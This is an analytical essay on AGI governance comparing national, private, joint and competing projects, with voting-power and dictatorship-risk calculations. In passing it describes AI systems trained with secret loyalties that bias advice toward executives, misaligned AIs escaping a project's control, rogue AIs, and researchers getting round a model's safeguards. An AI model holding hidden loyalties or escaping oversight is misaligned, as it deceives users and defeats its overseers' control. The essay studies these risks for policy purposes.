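As long as the government can control the winning company, a private win is in effect a national one, whether or not the government owns shares. The difference is then small for people in other countries, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed.

The distinction matters more within the winning country, because a separate company and government can refuse each other. Anthropic turned down some of the Pentagon's demands, and the government restricted Anthropic's models. Bostrom hopes to preserve this "dual veto". It would disappear if the government absorbed the company, or if a president and a chief executive agreed to work together. A merger could therefore concentrate power more than a win by a company that remained separate from its government.

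A company's win stops being a national one if the company escapes its government's control. This could happen if officials cannot manage without its AI, or if the company has moved enough of its weights and computing power abroad. The government would then be in much the same position as foreign governments. Anthropic's quick compliance in June suggests that an American company's win would begin as a national one. It would stay that way only if the government secured its control before the company became able to defy it.

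## Why might a joint project concentrate power less than a national one?

A president who wanted to use a national AGI project to become a dictator would have to overcome judges, legislators and perhaps company executives, who all live under the president's own government. In a joint project, other governments might also be able to stop the attempt, and the president could not dismiss or arrest their leaders. This is the simplest reason to expect a joint project to concentrate power less, but it applies only if those governments have enough authority over the project to obstruct the president.

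### "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmaking depends on their companies. Taiwan matters at least as much to chipmaking, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

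Other countries and very large companies could buy shares in the project, but only countries would vote. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build its models and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to have a big lead so that it can slow down or pause during an intelligence explosion without being overtaken.

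Members would promise not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 operations, about fifty times what Belfield estimates GPT-4 needed. A member could exceed it with the project's permission, if inspectors could confirm that the new model could not automate much AI research. The monopoly would therefore mainly cover AI that could set off an intelligence explosion, and a Japanese company might still train a very large model for medicine.

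Countries that stayed out would be "in good standing" if they kept to the training limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive roughly 1 per cent of the profits. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would spread access and money beyond the members, but only members would have influence over decisions.

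MacAskill wants no single country to end up controlling superintelligence, but he ranks this aim below political feasibility. To make the plan feasible, he gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle everything except a list of major decisions. Forethought's introduction to the series defends this by arguing that other countries need meaningful influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits.

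The US would have some reasons to accept even these limits. Allies could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee chip deliveries. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe an intelligence explosion is close. He suggests that a few democracies form a bloc before approaching the US, so they can bargain together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* cites the satellite organisation as proof that such a multilateral project can work, although satellites never gave any member the means to disarm the others.

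### Why a coalition might resist a dictator

MacAskill expects members of a joint project to demand checks because each will fear that the others could disempower it. The Dutch government, for example, would be reluctant to supply machines for a project that a future American president could turn against the Netherlands. This argument relies on self-interest, so it works even if none of the leaders is especially virtuous.

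But governments bargaining for their own protection may not protect anyone else. The Netherlands could win a rule against using the AI against other member countries and still leave a president free to use it against political opponents at home. The Dutch would have the most leverage before the project had its machines and its AGI, so they would need to secure the checks early and in a form that would last after they lost that leverage.

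His other argument is statistical. Few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so the median leader in a group of them is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another edition of a Forethought note, supplies an illustrative figure: a 20 per cent chance that any given democratic leader has authoritarian impulses. If nine leaders have one vote each, the median leader is authoritarian only if at least five of them are. With independent chances, the probability of that is

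P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

which comes to about 2 per cent. The coalition is therefore about ten times less likely than a single country to want a dictatorship.

The calculation fails if one member holds a majority of the votes, because that member's leader then decides, whatever the median leader wants, and the risk returns to 20 per cent. MacAskill's plan has this problem with every decision that needs only a simple majority, so his argument applies only to the major decisions, for which the United States would need support from other members.

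The note's own model is even simpler. If n leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2^n, which is 0.16 per cent for four leaders. The result depends on how many leaders a takeover would need, which can be far fewer than the number of members. For example, a project with nine members has n = 1 if the largest can act alone.

Coalitions also do better over time in this model. If a country has five leaders over 25 years, the chance that at least one is authoritarian is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. The chance that four countries all have authoritarian leaders at the same time, in at least one of those five terms, is only 0.8 per cent.

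All these figures assume that whether one country's leader is authoritarian is independent of whether another's is. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance of an international authoritarian wave, in which each leader has an 80 per cent chance of being authoritarian, and that the risk at other times is low enough to keep the average at 20 per cent. The chance that all four leaders are authoritarian then rises thirteenfold, from 0.16 to about 2.1 per cent. That is still far below the 20 per cent risk for a single leader, so the coalition keeps most of its advantage, but the exponential formula greatly understates its risk.

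Recent history gives some reason to worry about such waves. V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, says in its *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. It also lists the United States and Britain, both founders in MacAskill's plan, among ten countries that have newly begun to move towards autocracy. As Verfassungsblog notes, V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections but without strong checks on the government. A rule admitting only democracies could therefore let in a country that had already lost many of the protections the coalition was counting on.

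Weaker checks do not prove that a leader wants to be a dictator, and the 20 per cent figure is only an illustration. For a rough comparison, *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups, or rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting national leaders, between 1950 and 2022. That is about two a year worldwide. If there were about 150 countries on average, the rate was a little over 1 per cent per country per year, or roughly 5 per cent over a four-year term. The count covers dictatorships as well as democracies, so the rate for democracies could differ. It also leaves out leaders who wanted more power but saw no way to get it, and control of AGI might give such leaders a way.

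### How much does it matter how many people have a voice?

Forethought also argues that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including every country in the project. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to all of humanity adds only one or two more.

The table applies the same measure to the arrangements compared here, using approximate current populations.

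| Who has a voice | People | Orders of magnitude above one ruler | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0 | almost none |
| Americans | 340 million | 8.5 | 4% |
| Citizens of the nine founders | 760 million | 8.9 | 9% |
| Everyone | 8.2 billion | 9.9 | 100% |

If the American project stayed democratic, opening it to eight allies would gain less than half an order of magnitude. The scale argument for a joint project therefore depends mainly on whether it lowers the risk of dictatorship. If that risk fell from 20 to 2 per cent, the average outcome would improve by about 1.9 orders of magnitude, with four-fifths of the gain coming from the lower risk. If one member controlled the project and the risk stayed at 20 per cent, the average outcome would improve by about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

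Forethought counts the people in charge in powers of ten to measure moral diversity, the variety of values among them. Different values let people challenge one another's views and reach compromises. The hundredth person probably adds more to this variety than the hundred-millionth, so some kind of diminishing scale makes sense.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* derives a logarithmic scale from several simple models. In one, everyone values a dollar spent on some shared good at a small fraction, m, of a dollar spent on their own favourite project. If N people agree to contribute a dollar each, every contributor gives up one dollar and gets mN dollars' worth of benefit, so the deal is worthwhile once N reaches 1/m. If m is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and one, the chance that N people are enough is log₁₀(N)/6. Ten people have a one in six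 chance of being enough, a thousand have an even chance, and a million are certain to be enough.

In this model, adding people beyond a million brings no further benefit. Together, the essay's models put the ideal number of people in power at about 10,000 to a million. A democratic American project and a joint project would both give power to far more people than that. The models support Forethought's fear of rule by a tiny group, but give little reason to prefer nine democracies to one.

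The models rest on guesses about how common various values are. They also assume that people in power differ as much as randomly chosen humans, although a small group that seizes power is likely to be close-knit and similar. They leave out fairness, which is one reason the essay's best guess for the ideal number is above the range they suggest. Someone in Nigeria who has no vote in any founding country might reasonably prefer the last column of the table to the one beside it. Going from one ruler to a hundred million would still include only just over 1 per cent of humanity.

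Being represented is also much weaker than having control. A British voter could only help to replace, at the next election, a government that held a small share of the project's votes. A handful of leaders and their delegates would make the decisions. If nine leaders had equal power, the joint project would spread power about one order of magnitude more widely than a single ruler would. If one of them could decide alone, it would be no better than a national project on this count, however many citizens the other eight represented.

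### Does Belfield's ranking survive American control?

Belfield's ranking of private, national and allied projects uses more practical criteria. It runs from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Property | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair and share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
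| Safe | Nobody deploys the AI before rigorous tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race between rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistant to misuse | Little risk that the operator uses AI to control people or weaken democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could realistically happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the national project last on resistance to misuse because he sees it as a large concentration of power that a government could use to undermine democracy. He ranks the allied project first, partly because it would include several decision-makers. Yet he expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who would have no explicit decision-making rights. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies.

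Belfield thinks allies in a joint project would still have "voice" and "exit": they could object and, if nobody listened, leave. They would also know more about the project than about a secret national one. He contrasts a joint project with the Manhattan Project, which the US government funded through an account hidden from Congress and even the vice-president. An allied project would need public debate in several countries before it got funding, and would have to tell its members about big training runs.

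This openness could expose an attempted power grab early. But the allies might still be unable to stop it, since leaving would hurt the project only while it needed their money, chips or researchers. An ally that left later might lose its access to the AI without slowing the project. Belfield also doubts that Japan or South Korea could easily join a rival project, since both rely on the United States for defence against China.

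American control also weakens the case for the allied project's other high rankings. Belfield argues that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because it would be hard to win over the allies in secret. But if the United States only had to inform them, it could do so after the attack had begun. The argument for safety is weakened less, because pooled resources would still give the project a longer lead and more time for testing. The project would probably be more feasible, because the United States would give up less.

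The allied project is probably still safer from misuse than a purely national one, since informed allies are better than none, but the difference is small if they cannot block anything. Its advantage over the private project is more doubtful, because a partnership run by Washington could weaken the veto that company and government hold over each other without giving the allies a veto to replace it.

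### What a coalition could make worse

Involving more governments would mean more meetings and slower decisions. MacAskill worries that a joint project could fall behind its competitors, or that bureaucratic incompetence could cause it to lose control of its own AI. If it fell far enough behind, a country outside the coalition could win the race and gain the power that the coalition was meant to share.

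Secrets would also be harder to keep in a joint project. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project, though he notes that several Americans did the same. A thief who copied the weights would break the project's monopoly. That could spread power, though the most likely thief is a powerful state, and the theft could restart the race the project was supposed to end.

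It would also be harder for the rest of the world to use threats to restrain a successful coalition than a single winning country. As Forethought points out, a consortium would have greater military power, fewer potential enemies, and perhaps the whole chip supply chain among its members. In that case, the Netherlands and Japan could restrain the project only as members.

Suppose a national project has a 1 in 5 chance of dominating the world and a joint project, being stronger, has a 2 in 5 chance. If the national project, once dominant, has a 20 per cent chance of falling to a dictator, the overall risk of world dictatorship is 4 per cent. The joint project is safer only if its own chance of falling to a dictator, once dominant, is below 10 per cent. With nine equal members, that chance would be about 2 per cent. If one member controlled the project, it would be 20 per cent, and the overall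 risk would be 8 per cent, twice that of the national project.

MacAskill still thinks that well-regulated private development might concentrate power less than any joint project would. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* concedes that governments face fewer checks than companies do, so pushing for government control could make extreme concentration more likely. He has grown more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that commercial incentives would lead companies to make their AI act as intended. A mild explosion would give rivals a better chance of keeping up with the leader, so the world might have less need of a monopoly to prevent one country from winning.

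## Would several competing projects spread power more widely?

If rivals can keep up with the leading developer, competition might spread power without a joint project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue along these lines in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a rough research note that Forethought published in 2024 and updated in March 2025. They conclude that a single Western AGI project would probably be worse than several, because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and are more confident that nobody should be very sure that centralising would be good.

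### The case against a single Western project

A company's rivals know enough about AI to spot what it is doing wrong, and they have a reason to publicize it. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to escape much of this scrutiny. One danger is a secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. For example, executives might train a model to give everyone good advice except when the advice could weaken the executives' position. Experts at a competing company might catch the bias. Without a competitor, few people outside the project would know how to look for it.

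Similarly, in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the shutdown followed. Amazon builds its own models but has also invested in Anthropic, so it was not purely a rival.

Competition also gives developers a reason to sell access to their best models, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to one that doesn't. A monopoly can hold back its strongest systems without losing much business. If it did, the rest of the world would have worse AI, and anyone inside the project who planned a coup would have better AI than all their opponents.

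A single project would also be closer to the US government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to more of the state's resources, and the government and the project would be less able to check each other.

Careful design, such as Davidson's plan to confine the project to pre-training, could reduce these risks. But only a rule would keep a monopoly selling access, whereas a company would lose its income if it stopped. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that convincingly explains what would make a very powerful project keep obeying such rules.

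They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. A single project could give unchecked power to a few people with influence in government, or it could have strong checks and many companies selling its models. Several projects could operate under regulation that prevents disasters, or under rules that waste time without preventing any. Good versions of both need a competent US government, so a government that would run a single project badly might also regulate several badly.

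However, their bad version of several projects is mainly one in which safety fails. If the concern is power, the bad version is one in which every company obeys the same government, or one company is about to pull far ahead of the rest.

### How much of this applies to a joint project?

Hadshar and Davidson have an American project in mind, and only part of their argument carries over to one that several states share.

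The concern about losing rivals applies fully to a joint project. Its ban on outside work would remove the same American companies, and a worldwide ban would also remove the Chinese developers that a Western project would leave in place. Member governments would have their own reasons to expose wrongdoing, but they would need staff who understood frontier AI and could examine the models. A Dutch inspector who had never worked on such a model might miss a secret loyalty in it that a rival company's engineers would find.

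A single project has less incentive to sell access than competing projects do, and this mostly holds for a joint project too. A treaty could promise wide access, as MacAskill's plan does for countries in good standing, but the project would not lose customers to a competitor if it broke the promise.

The argument about closeness to one government carries over least to a joint project. If several governments have real authority over the project, it cannot easily merge with any one of them. Under MacAskill's plan, though, the American majority could still give the US government control of the project in most matters.

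Hadshar and Davidson also expect China to respond to a single Western project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal model weights. It might even blockade Taiwan to slow the project. A coalition of the United States and its allies would probably alarm China at least as much. A joint project that included China would remove this reason to race, but would mean sharing control with an authoritarian state.

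### Racing and safety

Supporters of a single project usually reply that competing developers who fear losing may skip safety work, or refuse to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most useful. If people then lost control of an AI, it could end up with the power, leaving little for human institutions to share.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow the companies too, and they also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research or building products that customers trust.

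Each extra project still adds a chance of a disastrous mistake. If every project had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14 per cent with three projects and about 23 per cent with five. In practice the risks are correlated, because developers use similar methods and can copy a safety technique that works. An AI that escaped from one of five projects would also face the other four projects' systems, whereas one that escaped from a monopoly might face nothing comparable.

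Much of the disagreement depends on how likely such an escape is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept everything they say about human power and still prefer a single project.

Their case also depends on effective regulation, which international competition makes harder to pass. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

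### Would competition last?

Rising costs could leave only one developer standing. Suppose n projects share the market equally. If total revenue is R and each must spend C to stay at the frontier, all of them can cover their costs only if

R/n ≥ C

If total revenue is $350 billion and each project costs $100 billion, the market can support three projects. Hadshar and Davidson use a two-project version of this example to argue that economies of scale reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. They add that competition encourages innovation and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

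The formula overestimates how many projects can survive, because competitors also push prices down. If a third project's entry cut total revenue to $250 billion, each project would receive about $83 billion and one would have to leave. Antitrust law would also do little against a monopoly that governments had created by treaty.

A harder problem arises if one developer automates its research and pulls decisively ahead. Competition would then only have delayed the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest several remedies. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The leader could be required to sell cheap API access to models close to its best, so that it could not hoard its capabilities or charge monopoly prices. It could also be required to sell rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth as much computing power as its best one, after adjusting for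 improvements in software.

The sale rule limits the leader's lead in capability, so faster progress shortens the lead it allows in time. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could be up to a year behind. At Forethought's illustrative pace of 100,000-fold in a year, it would grow tenfold every 2.4 months, and the leader would have to sell each model within that time.

Hadshar and Davidson think such measures could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, although the leader would still be extremely powerful. A regulator would have to know what the company had trained but not released, and act on it within weeks. The measures would also work mainly inside one country. The US government could force an American company to sell weights to its American rivals, but it would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company buy them. The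 measures would therefore probably produce several companies of similar strength under one government.

### How close are the rivals now?

No model since GPT-4 has kept the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capability index. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models led it, for a median of about seven weeks.

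Companies stay ahead longer than individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 before the company's own o1 overtook it and led for another 98, which kept OpenAI in front for more than six months. The six longest leads all belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, both American companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's table, was about eight points behind the leader.

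Epoch also counts even a tiny increase as a change of leader. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161 to 160, but in Epoch's later figures GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the two are best treated as level.

Another index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of every other company on 10 June. Five weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kimi K3 was within three (Artificial Analysis, July 2026 update). Part of this narrowing may be due to changes the firm made to the index in between. The lead was still changing in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

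#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could spread capability beyond the few leading companies. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

Epoch's method is lenient toward open models. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the older frontier model, the average delay grows to six months. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

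Other estimates put the delay in the same range but suggest it is shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that they trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

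That forecast has looked optimistic since Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October. Questions that are private or have hidden answers, which developers cannot train their models on, now make up 60 per cent of the score, and practical tasks count for more. The gap between the best open model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Part of the apparent closeness had probably come from developers tuning their models to public tests.

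The 12-point figure relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The gap to the best model with published weights was 26 points. Moonshot released Kimi's weights soon afterwards (PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*), so the 26-point figure is out of date.

Organizations that can download a model may also be unable to run it. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was about 10 points behind the leader, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points behind. A university with a copy of Kimi K3 might still depend on a cloud company to run it.

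Revenue is more concentrated than benchmark scores. Closed models took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. This matters for future competition because revenue pays for the next training run.

#### Is AI-driven research widening the gap?

None of these measures isolates the effect of AI-driven research. If such research were already producing a runaway leader, one company would probably stay on top for longer and by a growing margin. The changes of leader in 2026 are some evidence that this has not happened. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the public rankings could show a close race even after one company had won it.

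At the 100,000-fold pace, a seven-week lead would mean nearly five times as much effective computing power. A four-month lead would mean about 46 times as much, far above the tenfold limit in Hadshar and Davidson's sale rule.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

A network of public laboratories would combine some features of a joint project with some of competition. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes that a group of democracies set up independent nonprofit laboratories in several countries. He wants them to build AI that can defend people against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to.

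Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards, coordinate the work and perhaps pool computing power. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another and keep dangerous ones from everyone else. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance.

Bengio argues that having several laboratories under common rules, instead of one, would spread power as well as improve safety. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have comparable AI and could maintain a balance of power. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, that AI would face several defensive systems at least as capable.

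The balance would last only while the laboratories shared their work. A laboratory that automated its research and kept the results to itself could pull ahead, as a company could, and the umbrella organisation would have to notice in time to stop it. If the organisation pooled all the computing power at one site, whoever controlled the site could control every laboratory. Keeping the sites separate would be safer in this respect, but members might then have to pay for several data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. Every laboratory would also hold the others' secrets, so a thief could target the least secure one.

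Bengio wants regulation, but he worries that licensing could give dangerous power to the few developers allowed to work on the strongest systems. He does not ask governments to close the AI companies, so the network would probably compete with them, and it could protect people from their AI only if it kept up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Bengio relies on the other laboratories being strong enough to resist one that goes wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors, applies a similar idea to hostile states. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage its project, perhaps through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try to dominate.

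The paper opposes a "Manhattan Project" for AGI for the same reason. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025) quotes the paper's claim that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". The objection would also apply to a joint project that excluded a state strong enough to attack it.

The threat might not work, for several reasons. A rival might not be able to tell an intelligence explosion from ordinary work in the same data centres, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. States have not agreed on when a lead becomes intolerable, so a nervous state might attack too early and a cautious one too late. A cyberattack might delay the leader by only a few weeks, especially if the leader had copies of its model weights elsewhere. Bombing would do more damage, but few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over suspected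 progress in AI.

States could also respond by hiding their data centres or moving them underground, which would make them harder to sabotage and inspect. Even if deterrence worked perfectly, it would only stop states from dominating one another. A government could still use AI against its own citizens, because rival states would have no reason to bomb a data centre that didn't threaten them.

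## Who decides inside a project that many states share?

In a joint project, a government that objects to a plan can vote against it but has no rival AI of its own. Its vote matters only if it can change the result, and a member can own a sizeable share of the project even if its vote can never do so.

### Weighted votes and vetoes

Organisations that pool money often use weighted voting, in which members that pay more get more votes. A proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a threshold, such as half or two-thirds of the total. A member has a veto if no proposal can reach the threshold without that member's votes. Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes has a veto.

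A much smaller share is enough for a veto at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the money it contributes. The United States has had 16.5 per cent of the votes since 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. Amending the IMF's founding agreement or expelling a member requires 85 per cent, according to the IMF's list of special majorities. The other members have only 83.5 per cent between them, so the United States can block either decision, and it is the only country that can do so alone.

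In December 2023, governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, which also needed 85 per cent to pass (IMF (2023)). Without the American votes, support would have been about 76 per cent and the increase would have failed. A reform that governors approved in 2010 did not take effect for more than five years, largely because the US Congress did not consent until December 2015.

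### Counting swings

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each member's vote matters. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member holds a swing position in a combination that would fail without it. If member i holds kᵢ swing positions, its index is its share of all of them:

Bᵢ = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

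Three members, A, B and C, again have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs a simple majority. It can pass if A and B support it, if A and C do, or if all three do. A is essential in each case, so it holds three swing positions, while B and C hold one each. The index is therefore 60 per cent for A and 20 per cent each for B and C, although B has 1.5 times as many votes as C.

The index has two weaknesses: it counts every combination as equally likely, even if B and C never agree, and it mixes the power to pass proposals with the power to block them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the United States' power at the IMF is much greater than its share of the votes, but that its index falls steeply as the required majority rises. A proposal then needs more supporters, so more countries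 hold swing positions, but the high threshold also gives the United States its veto.

### Ordinary decisions in "Intelsat for AGI"

In MacAskill's plan, votes are allocated by equity. The United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders together have 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, and later investors, including companies without votes, can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

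The United States holds more than half the votes, and ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so it can decide them alone. Its Banzhaf index for these decisions, which is its share of the cases where one member's vote can change the result, is 100 per cent, and every other member's is zero. The United States is also always the median voter, because if all the votes were lined up from the most cautious to the most eager, the one in the middle would be American whatever the other members thought.

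A slightly smaller American share would change little by itself. Suppose the United States had 49 per cent of the votes and 17 other countries had 3 per cent each. The United States could win a vote with any one partner, while the others could win without it only if all 17 agreed. The American index would still be above 99.9 per cent. But if the 17 had promised always to vote together, their 51 per cent would decide every vote. The bloc of democracies that MacAskill hopes for could therefore control ordinary decisions only if it bargained the American share below half and kept voting together afterwards.

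### Major decisions

The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for certain major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what values and loyalties it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need nearly 15 percentage points of support from other members to pass a major decision. At the start, though, the 23 per cent set aside for later buyers would be unsold, and the plan has no rule for counting it. If unsold and company-held equity carries no votes and is left out of the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass any major decision alone.

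With 52 votes, the United States would lose its two-thirds majority once the total exceeded 78. The plan leaves unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes or only a share of the profits. If it carries votes, the total would start at 77, and other countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 available points to end that majority. If it doesn't, the total would start at 67, and they would have to buy more than 11. In that case, if companies bought 12 of the 23 points first, the United States would keep its two-thirds for as long as they held them.

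Even a brief period with two-thirds of the vote would be long enough to do lasting damage. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so the United States could use its temporary two-thirds to shorten the list of major decisions or abolish the two-thirds rule.

The result is almost the opposite if unsold equity counts towards the total, although nobody can vote with it, and countries in good standing have no votes. The threshold is then 66.7 votes out of 100, and the nine founders have 67. If the eight smaller founders each hold an equal share of just under 2 per cent, a major decision needs all nine founders, so New Zealand would have as strong a veto as the United States until other countries bought in.

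Forethought's summary of the plan includes another safeguard, which the draft treaty omits. Two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. That means six of the nine must say yes, and any four can block it, including the four chosen for their role in chipmaking. MacAskill says many of his specifics are surely wrong. The omission may be an oversight, but a government that signed the draft as written would not have this protection.

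The table gives the Banzhaf index in each case. The last row assumes that ten countries buy the 23 per cent in equal parts and that countries in good standing have no votes.

| Type of decision and how votes are counted | United States | Each other founder | Each later buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major, two-thirds of 77 votes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major, two-thirds of 77 votes plus six founders | 25% | 9% | 0% |
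| Major, unsold equity counts towards the total | 11% | 11% | none yet |
| Major, ten countries buy all 23 per cent | 93% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the United States has 58 per cent of the votes but 93 per cent of the swing positions. It needs about another 9 per cent of the votes, which thousands of different combinations of other states could provide.

The founders' voting rule also greatly affects the risk of dictatorship. If the United States can pass major decisions alone, the risk is 20 per cent, Forethought's illustrative figure for a single leader. If an authoritarian president also needs at least five of the eight other leaders to have the same impulses, the risk falls to about 0.2 per cent, assuming the leaders' impulses are independent.

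Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand may not be independent in practice, because they rely on the United States for intelligence and defence. If they always voted with it, the United States would need only one more founder's vote.

### Decisions a veto cannot reach

The draft's list omits some of the most important decisions, including whether to change the treaty's training limit and whether to let a member exceed it. The United States could apparently make both decisions alone. For example, it could let an American company train a larger model outside the project, subject to the treaty's inspections.

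The list also omits starting a new training run inside the project and using the project's own AI for AI research. A safety policy that needed two-thirds support could restrict both. Without such a policy, the other founders could block the release of a model to hospitals but would have no vote on whether to begin an intelligence explosion. The draft does not name anyone to settle disputes over which decisions are major. If the board settled them by simple majority, the United States would decide.

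A veto also cannot force action. Four founders could stop a deployment under the summary's rule, but they could not order a pause in training that the American majority wanted to continue. They could not punish the United States for breaking the treaty either, because enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes and all the other members together can never have more than 48 per cent.

### Dominance without votes

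A state can also influence decisions before a vote. This is informal dominance, which means control of an institution's decisions beyond what its formal rules grant.

Suppose the board must decide whether to deploy a new model. The director chooses when to raise the question and which options to offer, so the state that picked the director may already have influenced the outcome. The staff write the board's safety report, and if most of them come from one country, they may judge the risks as its officials would, without being asked to. A government that is about to pay for the next data centre can delay its payment to put pressure on the board. Its officials may also work in the same city as the researchers and hear about problems informally, a week before the Dutch board member gets a summary. If the largest member still expects to lose the vote, it can threaten to leave and build AGI alone,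 which a small member such as New Zealand could not credibly do.

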